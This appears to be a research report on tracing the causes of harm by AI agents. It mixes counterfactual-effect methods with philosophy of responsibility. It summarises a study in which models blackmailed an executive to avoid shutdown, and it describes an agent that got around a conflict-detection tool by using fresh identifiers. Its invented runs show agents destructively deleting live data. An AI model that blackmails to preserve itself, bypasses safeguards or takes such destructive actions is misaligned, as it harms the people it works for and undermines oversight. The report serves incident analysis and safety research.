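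The tool failed because the agent gave repeated operations new identifiers. In one version, the researchers supplied the right identifiers for the operations in the failed block. The tool flagged a conflict three times, and each time the agent bypassed it by using a new identifier. The agent may have been determined to repeat the action, or it may not have recognized that it was repeating one. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to tell the agent plainly which changes had already taken effect, and they did not test that.

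### Resampling the agent's reasoning before it acts

In all of these experiments, the agent has already changed its environment. An investigator can avoid this problem by resampling the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If nothing else changes while the model reasons, the same outcomes remain possible after every sentence, so any rise in H comes from the agent's growing tendency to cause harm.

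*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) did this with a blackmail scenario that Anthropic published the same year. A model called Alex manages a company's email. It learns that an executive, Kyle, plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails to suggest that blackmail was the only way to stop the wipe. Colleagues had already tried persuasion, and the chief executive was on a flight. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of 100 trials and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

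In a scenario like this, the agent has no harmless way to reach its goal, but it can always refuse to act. In Anthropic's demonstration, the first option the model listed was to do nothing and accept the shutdown. If harm means blackmail, L is therefore 0, even for a model with an H of 0.96. L would be high only if harm meant failing to prevent the shutdown, and a report that confused the two definitions could present blackmail as unavoidable when the model chose it.

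Macar and colleagues took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open models. They cut each piece off before every sentence in turn and let the model continue 100 times from each cut. Comparing outcomes with and without a sentence measures its immediate effect, but models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning again whenever the idea returned. They define an idea's resilience as the number of cuts needed before it stops returning.

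To measure what an idea contributes, they use only continuations in which it never comes back:

importance = D(outcomes when the idea never appears ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience and disappeared after about one to four cuts. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which equals a shift of roughly two to four percentage points for an outcome with even odds. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more and were harder to remove.

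*Thought Branches* concludes in its ICLR 2026 abstract that the self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". Its discussion is rightly more careful, because removing a sentence about survival does not remove whatever in the model may favour survival, and a model could act on a motive that it never writes down. Still, the finding shows that an investigator should test an agent's stated reason before treating it as the cause of the agent's choice.

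Applying the method to run A would show how much the wrong note matters. If the agent kept rewriting the note whenever the investigator removed it, removing it once would not produce a neutral context. If the agent did not return to the idea but still deleted the volume, something else would have led to that choice, and the note would have been an excuse for it.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserted text can give misleading results. They added sentences to the blackmail reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concern or alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts usually had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An investigator who pastes "Check whether this volume is live" into run A's reasoning and sees no change may have found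 only that the agent ignores text unlike its own.

Bad reasoning can also keep influencing a model after its source is removed. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint favouring a wrong answer. Macar and colleagues selected reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, then removed the hint and placed the opening sentences of that reasoning after the same question. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they carried over more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. In run A, deleting the wrong note may therefore not be enough if the agent has already written several paragraphs that assume it is correct.

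### What agreement between runs can show

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026) looks for commitment inside the model. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for evidence. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its processing at that point. For each question, they then averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states from every pair of runs.

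Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states had less variation in run length, with a correlation of −0.35. But much of this correlation came from runs that had read the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better, at −0.63, and once the researchers accounted for it, the hidden states added almost no predictive power. On the harder questions, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and variation was close to zero even before this adjustment.

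Similarity averaged 0.90 for questions the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups' scores overlapped. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs less variable than adding filler text did, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

Ten continuations of run A might have very similar internal states if they all delete the volume, but also if they all check when the database last wrote to it. After step 3, the volume is missing and the errors are the same in every continuation, so the states could converge because of the environment rather than a shared intention. Similarity is evidence of a harmful commitment only if the investigator also knows what the continuations agree on and that a safe outcome was still possible.

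A measure based on later contrary evidence comes closer to what "premature" means. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that research questions on the web, and measured the share of an agent's accepted conclusions that were later invalidated by evidence it found. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the share was 31.7% in an ordinary run. It rose to 46.4% when the agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs, and fell to 24.0% when it started from the most plausible. Nothing outside the agent prevented it from revising these conclusions, so the starting belief affected the share only through the context.

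## Tracing one action's effect through the world and through later choices

The crossed test swaps a whole context and a whole world state, but a single action often changes both. When an agent deletes a volume, the volume disappears from storage and a confirmation appears in the agent's context. The deletion can cause harm through the missing volume, through the choices the agent makes after reading the confirmation, or through both together.

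### Changing one action and keeping the luck

To find out what one action did, an investigator can ask how the same run would have ended if the agent had acted differently at that step and every chance event had turned out the same. The difference between the two endings is the action's counterfactual effect. Chance events include whether a restore fails, whether a storage job aborts and which words the model samples.

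Resampling draws these events again, so it averages over everything the storage job might have done. In run B, launching the job raised the probability of losing the data by 0.90 on average compared with not launching it, which is the figure an operator needs when deciding whether to permit such jobs. To find the counterfactual effect of this particular launch, the investigator keeps fixed how the job behaved in the actual run, where it destroyed the data. Not launching it would certainly have saved the data, so the counterfactual effect was 1.

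To calculate the action's effect, the investigator first infers the chance events from the record, then changes the action and runs a model of the agent and its environment forward with the inferred events. A record rarely determines these events completely, so the investigator samples many sets of events that fit the record and averages the results.

### Splitting the effect in two

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide this effect between the environment and the choices of everyone who acts afterwards, including the agent that took the action. (The paper first appeared in October 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICML published it the following year.)

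In their worked example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician accepts or overrides them. In the recorded run, the clinician follows the AI at step 10, the patient receives mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

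Let Y(x, z) be the expected outcome when the environment receives action x but all later actions are the ones that would have followed action z. The recorded action is r and the alternative is a.

total counterfactual effect = Y(a, a) − Y(r, r)

total agent-specific effect = Y(r, a) − Y(r, r)

reverse state-specific effect = Y(r, a) − Y(a, a)

The total agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through later choices. The patient still gets the recorded treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after the alternative. That raises the probability of success from 0 to about 0.374.

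The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the probability of success when the patient in the full alternative receives the recorded treatment at step 10 and all later actions stay the same. The probability falls from 0.82 to 0.374, an effect of about −0.446.

Theorem 3.3 in the paper states that

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In the example, 0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446), so Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of the effect to later choices and 54.4% to the patient's condition. The decomposition holds because Y(r, a) appears in both terms on the right and cancels.

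### Why the state effect runs in reverse

A more natural way to measure the environment's part would be to change the action and keep all later actions as recorded, which gives Y(a, r) − Y(r, r). This forward effect and the agent-specific effect add up to the total effect only if the two routes do not interact.

The agent-specific and forward state effects did interact in a grid game that Triantafyllou and colleagues built, so they did not add up to the total effect. Two trained actors carry coloured objects to delivery points, following instructions from a planner that runs on a Llama 2 language model. Coloured cells have a penalty, which is much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, one actor picked up a pink object and took the pink route. The alternative forced it to pick up a green object, and the planner then sent it along the green route.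 The penalty for a green cell averages 40 points for an actor carrying pink and 10 for one carrying green, so the value of the green route depended on the actor carrying the green object.

The parts in the theorem's version always add up to the total effect, because subtracting the reverse effect gives the environment's contribution after later choices have changed. That contribution is the forward state effect plus the entire interaction. Assigning the interaction to the environment is a convention, and an investigator who changed the environment first would assign it to later choices instead.

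In a second experiment on the same run, the researchers changed the planner's instruction rather than the actor's action, so that the planner told the actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but it came about by a different route. The reverse effect was now zero, because a planner can change the grid only through what the actors do. The game was simple enough to calculate the true values, and the estimates, each from 100 samples, matched them to within their standard errors.

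### What the split assumes

Even complete records of behaviour cannot show what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose an operator has two restore tools, each of which fails one night in five, and can use only one per night. Tonight the first tool failed. If both tools always fail on the same nights, the second would have failed too. If they fail independently, it would have had a four-in-five chance of working, and if they never fail on the same night, it would have worked. The operator would expect the same records in all three cases.

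To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the chance events behind different variables are independent and that "noise monotonicity" holds. Under noise monotonicity, each variable's possible values have an order, and a higher draw of chance never produces a lower value, whatever came before. For the restore tools, with failure ranked below success, this implies that bad luck for one tool on a given night is also bad luck for the other. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced the condition, shows that an effect through chosen agents cannot in general be calculated from observed behaviour when the outcome comes more than one step later. Noise monotonicity makes the counterfactual version calculable.

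No number of recorded runs can refute the monotonicity assumption, because any set of observed probabilities is consistent with some model that satisfies it. When the values have no natural ranking, their order is also a choice. The researchers repeated the sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen orders and got similar average results, which suggests that the choice of order had little effect on those averages but doesn't show that monotonicity holds. They acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice and suggest reporting bounds instead of single numbers.

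### The sepsis experiments

The larger test used 600 simulated treatments that had failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried every alternative action and kept the 8,728 that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The results therefore apply to decisive mistakes and may not hold for smaller ones.

The researchers measured each alternative's effect through the clinician's later actions alone, through the AI's alone, and through both. The separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, because the AI and the clinician respond to each other. They divided the joint effect using the Shapley value, a game theory rule that averages what each agent's response adds over every order in which the agents could be included. As a sensible measure should, this gave the clinician a smaller share as the simulated clinician became less likely to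 override the AI, and no share when the clinician never overrode it.

They also divided the state effect among time steps, according to how much knowing the chance events at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the worked example, they attributed almost all of it to the patient's condition at step 13, three steps after the disputed treatment. Across 437 other actions, a few steps usually accounted for most of the effect. An investigator with limited time could use this to decide which later states to reconstruct most carefully. The method cannot divide the effect when nothing is random.

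The clinician and AI in these tests were simple simulated policies, and the only language model in the study was the planner in the grid game. No comparable test exists for an agent with a command line and a live database.

### Step 1 in runs A and B

In both runs, the alternative is an agent that does not take step 1. With chance held fixed, the four combinations give these outcomes:

| Effect of step 1 on the world | Later actions | Run A | Run B |
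|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | Lost | Lost |
| As recorded | As they would be without step 1 | Survives | Lost |
| Removed | As recorded | Lost | Survives |
| Removed | As they would be without step 1 | Survives | Survives |

If survival counts as 1 and loss as 0, the total effect of leaving out step 1 is 1 in each run. In run A, the agent-specific effect is 1 and the reverse effect is 0, because the note led to the loss only through the deletions that followed. In run B, the agent-specific effect is 0 and the reverse effect is −1, because once the job is running, acting as if nobody had launched it does not save the data.

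### When neither route is enough

In run C, an invented example, an agent runs a faulty archiving script at step 1. The script should copy the volume's snapshots to safer storage, but it deletes them and prints a message that a verified backup is in place. The agent believes the message and deletes the volume, which it would otherwise have kept. The operator restores a missing volume whenever a snapshot exists.

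| Snapshots | Volume | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Survives |
| Kept | Deleted | Survives after a restore |
| Deleted | Kept | Survives |
| Deleted | Deleted | Lost |

The script's damage would have been harmless without the false message, and the false message would have been harmless without the damage.

For the recorded loss, the theorem attributes the whole effect to the agent's later choices. If the snapshots are gone but the agent acts as it would have without the script, it keeps the volume and the data survives, so the agent-specific effect is 1 and the reverse effect is 0. But an investigator could equally start from a safe run and ask what adding the script does. Changing only the later choices then means deleting the volume while the snapshots still exist, which loses no data. The agent-specific effect is now 0, and the theorem attributes the whole effect to the environment,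 even though the events are the same.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem for two steps that cause a failure only together. If the investigator holds one step at its bad value and tests the other, each appears fully responsible, and the effects sum to about 2. If the investigator redraws the other step, each effect is close to 0. Shah also uses the Shapley value, which divides responsibility equally between the two steps. In a synthetic test with a known total of 0.91, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step that did not matter.

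An equal division is fair but a poor guide to repairs. In run C, fixing either the script's damage or its message would have prevented the whole loss, but a manager told that each accounts for 50% might think both repairs were necessary.

Shares can also go far outside the range from 0% to 100%. In the grid game, a sampled alternative run scored about 16 points more than the recorded one. By a rough calculation from the published penalties, carrying the matching object along the green route was worth around 120 points, so the change of route alone must have lowered the score by about 100. The environment therefore contributed more than 700% of the 16-point difference, and later choices contributed less than −600%.

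Reporting the four outcomes themselves, or at least listing the interaction separately, is clearer. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studies chatbots with long-term memory and divides an error's effect into the part that passes through the stored memory, the part that passes through later questions, and an interaction. Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the questions, and repairing both removed nearly all of the error's effect. Both routes pass through text that the model reads, so the study does not cover damage to anything outside that text.

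### Where the context belongs

In the model used by Triantafyllou and colleagues, agents choose actions based on the current state. A language-model agent chooses based on its context, so an investigator has to decide where in the model to put that context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) includes the current prompt in the state. Shah defines the state as the instructions, tool descriptions and full message history, and leaves out real tools with side effects. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats the agent's history as the input to its policy and counts its internal reasoning steps as actions.

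If the context is part of the state, then writing the wrong note in run A changes the state, just as launching the job does in run B. The theorem still gives the right totals, because it fixes the later actions directly and the note can destroy data only through them. But restoring a state and letting the agent continue is likely to mislead an investigator, because restoring the state from before the note also removes the note. The data then survives, so step 1 seems to have done its harm by changing the world, although it changed only the agent's context.

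Context and world state therefore need separate variables:

next world state = f(world state, action, chance)

next context = g(context, action, what the tools return)

next action = π(next context, chance)

With this arrangement, the world can influence the agent only through what the tools return. The note in run A enters only the context. The script in run C changes the world by deleting the snapshots and changes the context by printing its message, and the investigator can vary either change while holding the other fixed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same separation and add a third variable for the state of running processes. They note that editing the history in a fixed world measures only the effect of what the agent sees in that world. If the error also damaged the world, the investigator can measure its total effect only by going back to before the error or by changing the history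 and the world together.

### Keeping a language model's luck fixed

The model's own randomness is harder to hold fixed than a storage job's. An investigator who runs the model can save the random numbers behind each word and reuse them after changing the context. But Pona and colleagues show that this can preserve the wording of a choice and lose its meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to confront a lion. Reusing the random numbers makes option 2 more likely again, although the cautious agent would more plausibly hide. They suggest preserving the meaning instead, which requires someone to decide which features of it matter.

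Even an identical call to a commercial model may return a different reply. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often replies differ, but they show that a seed does not guarantee the same reply.

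Holding chance fixed can still be worthwhile in a good simulator. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) estimated what would have happened if an operator had given different instructions to an agent that configures a mobile network. They reused the model's recorded randomness and inferred the network's randomness from its observed performance. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they reran the system with the new instructions and fresh randomness. The "real" network was a detailed simulation, and the agent made only one configuration decision per case, so the study did not test the method on a long run.

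### When the extra work is worthwhile

The crossed test needs no causal model and no assumption about how chance would have turned out. For run A, it shows that the note accounts for most of the danger, so tracing the note's effect would add little. Tracing also adds little whenever the suspect action changed only the context or only the world, or when an operator just needs to know whether it is safe to let this agent continue.

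Tracing is more useful when one action changed both the world and later choices, as in run C. There, removing the context that followed the script would show that the agent no longer deletes the volume, but not that the loss also required the missing snapshots. Tracing is also useful when several agents or people responded to the action and the investigator needs to know whose responses mattered.

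Tracing an action's effect takes considerable resources. It can require environment snapshots and random seeds as well as the text of the run, according to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). In the grid game, one of the three agents was a language model, and it took more than 90% of the time needed to sample an alternative run. The number of calculations needed to divide the effect exactly among later agents also grows exponentially with the number of agents, although sampling can reduce it.

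An investigator with a deterministic replica can often get the four outcomes more easily. For run C, the investigator runs the agent with and without the script, records its later commands each time, and replays each list of commands in the other run's world. Only the model's choices are random, so the investigator doesn't need to infer chance events in the environment. Some replayed commands may fail because they refer to things that don't exist in that world, such as a deleted snapshot, and the investigator should report these failures with the result. Repeating the process with fresh samples from the model gives average effects rather than the effect in the recorded run, but choosing a repair usually depends on the averages.

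## Which of the two a question about cause concerns

An operator may ask what caused a loss in order to choose a repair, but also to decide whether anyone should have foreseen the loss, whether to keep using the agent, or who should pay for the damage. In run A, the relevant cause is the wrong note at step 1 for some of these questions and the deletion at step 3 for others, so two people can name different causes even when they agree on all the facts.

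### Four questions about one loss

| Question | What answers it | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When could someone have predicted the harm? | H, as far as an observer could estimate it at the time | After step 1, when H reaches 0.90 | After step 1, when H reaches 0.90 |
| What does the run show about the agent? | H with the agent's own context and a safe outcome still open, compared with H in a neutral context | Step 1: the note raises losses from 0.10 to 0.90 | Step 1: the agent took a risk that it takes in one run in nine |
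| When could intervention last have prevented the harm? | L | Just before step 3 | Just before step 1 |
| Who or what is responsible? | No probability alone; also what each party knew, could do and had a duty to do | Step 3, traced back to the unchecked note at step 1 | Step 1, if the agent could have learned of the risk |

The harm was equally likely after step 1 in both runs, but an observer's ability to predict it would have depended on what they could see. An observer of run A who did not know which volume held the live database would have found nothing alarming in the note. An event can also be a sign of harm without contributing to it. At step 2 of run B, the agent's reading of a log line raises H by 0.05 but does not change the data.

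Commitment is only part of what a run shows about an agent. Run B's agent was never committed, but it launched the job. Over 1,000 runs, it would launch about 111 such jobs and lose about 100 databases. Run A's agent would write about 111 wrong notes and also lose about 100 databases. The two agents are equally dangerous to a company that deploys them widely, although Run A's agent needs a check on its beliefs and Run B's needs a block on the storage job.

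The last chance to intervene came two steps later in run A than in run B. Assigning responsibility requires facts that neither H nor L contains, including facts about people, such as whoever gave the agent its credentials or approved its command.

### Three views of "the cause"

On the choice view, the cause of a harmful action is the agent's choice. The note explains why the agent in run A deleted a live database, whereas the missing snapshots only help to explain why the loss was permanent. An agent also takes its tendencies to its next job, where the backups may be better or worse, so anyone deciding whether to use it again needs to know how it chooses, even if a backup happened to prevent a loss last time.

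This view does not explain all outcomes. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, the destroyed rows came back on Cassandra but not on MySQL, and the agents' choices cannot account for that difference.

On the last-alternative view, the cause of a harmful outcome lies at the point where the last safe alternative disappeared. The harm was avoidable until then, so an explanation of it has to include whatever made it unavoidable. An investigator can test for this point without a theory of what the agent believed. The view also applies to losses that involved no agent, such as a disk failure after the snapshots had expired.

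Its weakness is that a trivial event can remove the last alternative. Suppose that restores always work, and that the provider erases a deleted volume's snapshots at midnight. An agent deletes the live volume at nine in the morning and nobody notices. L stays at 0 all day, because one message to the operator would bring the data back, and rises to 1 at midnight. On the last-alternative view, the cause is then a routine clean-up that ran for every customer that night, because the deletion did not raise L.

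According to the contrast view, a claim about "the cause" is incomplete until someone states the question and what the outcome is being compared with. The note explains why run A's agent deleted this volume rather than leaving it alone. The loss was permanent, rather than reversible with an afternoon's work, because the agent had deleted the snapshots. It did that at step 2, which leaves L unchanged and raises H by only 0.05, so a reader would not have noticed that step from either curve.

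The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a similar point in 1986 about what a person ought to do. They wrote that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to" (quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009). They judge a single action by comparing it with what the agent would do instead, but they determine what the agent ought to do at a given time by comparing all the specific actions possible then. Their subject is obligation, so this supports the contrast view of causes only by analogy.

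The post doubts that the question matters much, because everyone can agree on the result of each comparison and disagree only about which comparison the English words refer to. The same is probably true of causes, but people act on the answer. After a deletion, a hosting company would rather ask why the agent issued the command, and the agent's developer would rather ask why there was no backup. An investigator should therefore state the contrast before looking for the cause, just as they should fix the permitted continuations before estimating L. With that precaution, the contrast view is the best of the three, because each of the other two correctly answers one well-formed question but is wrong when treated as the answer to all of them.

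### The thrown stone

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a man who has made himself ill by living without restraint and disobeying his doctors. He could once have stayed well, but he can't now recover just by wishing to. Aristotle compares him to someone who has thrown a stone and can't get it back. Throwing it was in the thrower's power, because "the moving principle was in you".

Launching the storage job in run B is much like throwing the stone. The agent cannot call the job back afterwards, but that does not excuse the launch. An investigator who finds that L is now high still has to ask who raised it.

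The stone example can't distinguish the choice view from the last-alternative view, because the thrower makes the choice and loses the last alternative in the same movement. In run A, these events are two steps apart.

Aristotle then applies the same comparison to character. He argues that people who have become unjust could have avoided it at the start but can no longer be otherwise. Their own character stops them, whereas the stone is out of reach because of the world. An unjust man may have an honest course open to him and still not take it, which is closer to commitment than to lock-in. The comparison serves Aristotle's purpose, which was to show that people are responsible in both cases. But it would mislead someone looking for a repair, because an operator can end the commitment in run A by removing a false sentence from the context, and nothing comparable will bring back the stone.

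### The locked room

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke holds that he stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave: "Voluntary, then, is not opposed to necessary, but to involuntary." In another of Locke's examples, a man falls against his will when a bridge breaks under him.

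The willing stayer is like the locked-in agent from the start of this report that would delete the volume again, and the falling man is like the one that has understood its mistake too late. Neither man can avoid what happens to him, so H and L would both be 1. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to unlock the door or repair the bridge and see what each man did. The crossed test does this for an agent.

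Whether the willing stayer's choice causes him to stay is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* reports an objection from the scholar Stuart: since the man could not have left, his choice does not cause him to stay, or at best is one of several sufficient causes. The entry replies that an outcome with two sufficient causes has two causes, so both the choice and the lock keep him there. If that is right, commitment and lock-in may both cause a harm, and asking which one did can be a mistake. But the man never tries the door, so it is doubtful that the lock helps keep him there.

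Locke also thinks that a paralysed man who prefers to sit still does so voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* record a worry that if the man knows he cannot move, he may be unable to willingly refrain from moving. Similarly, an agent that has read "volume not found" can no longer decide whether to keep the volume.

### An obstacle that plays no part

People often excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects such excuses to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argues that the principle is false.

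Frankfurt begins with men who each decide to do something for their own reasons and are then threatened with a severe penalty unless they do it. One man panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks this man is hardly responsible for the action, though he may be responsible for the earlier decision. Another would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision instead. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, because the threat did not influence him.

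A critic could reply that a threatened man can always refuse and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him to do it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do it, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

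Frankfurt explains the verdict by imagining the case without Black. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's presence explains nothing about the action. Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

An agent could face a similar obstacle if a faulty control program rewrote any plan that would spare the live volume, and nobody could switch the program off in time. Suppose the agent writes its own wrong note and plans the deletion unprompted, so the program never has to intervene. L was 1 throughout, but the note still explains why the agent deleted the volume. This supports the choice view for actions but not for outcomes, because correcting the note would not have saved the data. An operator who repaired only the agent would lose the next database too.

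Black also restricts Jones more than most lock-in restricts an agent. He leaves Jones only one action, whereas the agent in run B can take any action after the launch but cannot change the outcome.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one of the main replies to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some earlier sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, such as a hesitation or a particular brain state. Jones could have given or withheld that sign, so he had an alternative, though a slight one. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that a hesitation is not another course of action, and that it is hard to see why Jones's responsibility should depend on it. In the agent's case, the slight alternative is at least useful as evidence. If the agent had planned to spare the volume, the program would have had to rewrite the plan, so investigators could tell from a log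 of rewrites whose decision led to the deletion.

Other critics object to how much the example is supposed to prove. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like this should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) allows that responsibility may not require control, but denies that Frankfurt's argument therefore makes responsibility compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix every later one. An investigator can leave both disputes open, because an incident report needs only Frankfurt's point that an obstacle which played no role in an action cannot explain it, and his critics can accept that.

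### What an agent would do and what it could do

Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a student's paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. She is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

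Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, under the name Holly Goldman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Jackson and Pargetter used a version of it in 1986 to defend actualism, the view that a person's obligations depend partly on what she would do. Actualism implies that the person in the case should decline. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course she could take.

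H corresponds roughly to what an agent would do, and L to what it could do. If harm means that the student gets no offer, then after Procrastinate agrees, H is 1 because she is committed, and L is 0 because nothing has locked her in. A supervisor deciding whether to let an agent carry on should reason like an actualist, because the agent will probably do what it usually does. A developer asking what the agent ought to have done after writing its note needs the possibilist's comparison, in which the best option was to stop and check.

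The match is imperfect. The debate usually assumes a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do, while H allows for run A's agent sparing the data one time in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person might fail to act well because of ignorance, clumsiness or an inability to understand the task, but sets these causes aside to focus on flaws of character. H includes failures from all of these causes.

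L differs from "could" because L may include what other people or a stronger model could do. Aristotle narrows this gap a little by counting what our friends can do for us as possible for us "in a sense", since the action starts with us. That would cover an operator who restores a snapshot at the agent's request, but not a stronger model that takes over from the agent.

A single probability of harm also cannot represent the three outcomes in the professor's case.

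| What counts as harm | If she agrees | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| No job offer | H = 1, L = 0 | H = 0, L = 0 |
| Anything less than a first-rate offer | H = 1, L = 0 | H = 1, L = 1 |

Under the narrow definition, H favours declining and L does not distinguish between the options. Under the broad one, L favours agreeing and H does not distinguish between them. An investigator comparing losses of different sizes should therefore weight each loss by its size and calculate the expected loss, both for what the agent would do and for the best it could do.

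Actualism seems to contradict itself here, because it implies that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that the best thing for her to do is to agree and then write the review. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she ought to decline only because she would not write the review, and that this reason would no longer hold if she did agree and write it.

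The same holds for an agent with a high H. "It would have deleted the volume anyway" describes the agent's tendencies, but a safe course may still have been open to it. Commitment is therefore a poor excuse, though lock-in can be a good one if somebody else caused it.

### When something else would have destroyed the data anyway

In run D, another invented case, a technician at the storage provider has scheduled the wrong disk, which holds the live volume and its snapshots, to be erased at noon. Nobody can cancel the erasure or copy the data in time. At 11:50, an agent that has written the same wrong note as in run A deletes the volume and all the snapshots, so the erasure at noon runs on an empty disk.

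If harm means the data is gone by the end of the day, H and L were both 1 before the agent began. Under the usual test, something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, neither the agent nor the erasure caused the loss, since each would have destroyed the data without the other.

Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case where either of two routes might have produced the outcome, but one operated and prevented the other from operating. Black is also a preempted cause, because Jones's own decision left Black nothing to do. In overdetermination, both routes operate and either would have been enough.

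Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use a model made of equations to identify the causes of a particular event. Halpern later modified their definition. On his version, an event is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary. For run D, the equations are:

agent destroys data = agent deletes the volume and snapshots

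erasure destroys data = erasure runs, and the agent has not already destroyed the data

data lost = agent destroys data, or erasure destroys data

In the actual run, the erasure destroyed nothing. If the investigator keeps that fact fixed, the data would have survived had the agent not deleted anything, so the agent's deletion is a cause. The erasure is not a cause, because the agent would still have destroyed the data if the erasure had never run, whichever actual facts the investigator keeps fixed.

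The answer changes with the order of events.

| What happens | Cause of the loss on Halpern's modified definition |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes everything at 11:50, and the erasure finds nothing at noon | The agent's deletion |
| The erasure destroys the data at noon, and the agent issues its delete commands at 12:10 | The erasure |
| Both destroy the data at the same instant, and either would have been enough | The two together, but neither alone |

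The original Halpern–Pearl definition gives a different answer for the last row. It lets the investigator test whether the agent was a cause while supposing that the erasure did not run, and vice versa, so both count as causes.

H and L are both 1 just before the loss in every row, so an investigator cannot tell from these probabilities what destroyed the data. That requires a record of which event reached the data first. The agent makes the same choice in all three cases, and that choice is equally good evidence in each case of how the agent would behave elsewhere.

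Run D also counts against the last-alternative view. The technician's order removed the last safe outcome, but in the first row it destroyed nothing. Because of the order, nobody could have kept the data past noon, but the data was already gone at 11:51 because of the agent. An insurer asking how much worse off the agent left the owner would find that the owner lost ten minutes of access. A manager deciding whether to use the agent again should be as worried as after run A.

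These verdicts depend on how the investigator writes the causal model. If the model contains only "data lost = agent deletes, or erasure runs", it omits which of the two destroyed the data, and run D looks like overdetermination. The extra variables that record this are justified here because the logs would show that the disk was already empty when the noon erasure ran, but real logs may not be so clear.

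Philosophers still disagree about the definitions too. Dyrkolbotn (2017) observes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meanings of both terms tend to remain elusive. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate the "principle of presumption", which he defends. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists later alternatives, including Beckers's definition of a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. In 2025, Beckers extended this approach to models in which the same conditions can lead to different results. An investigator would need such an extension for run B, where the storage job sometimes leaves the data intact.

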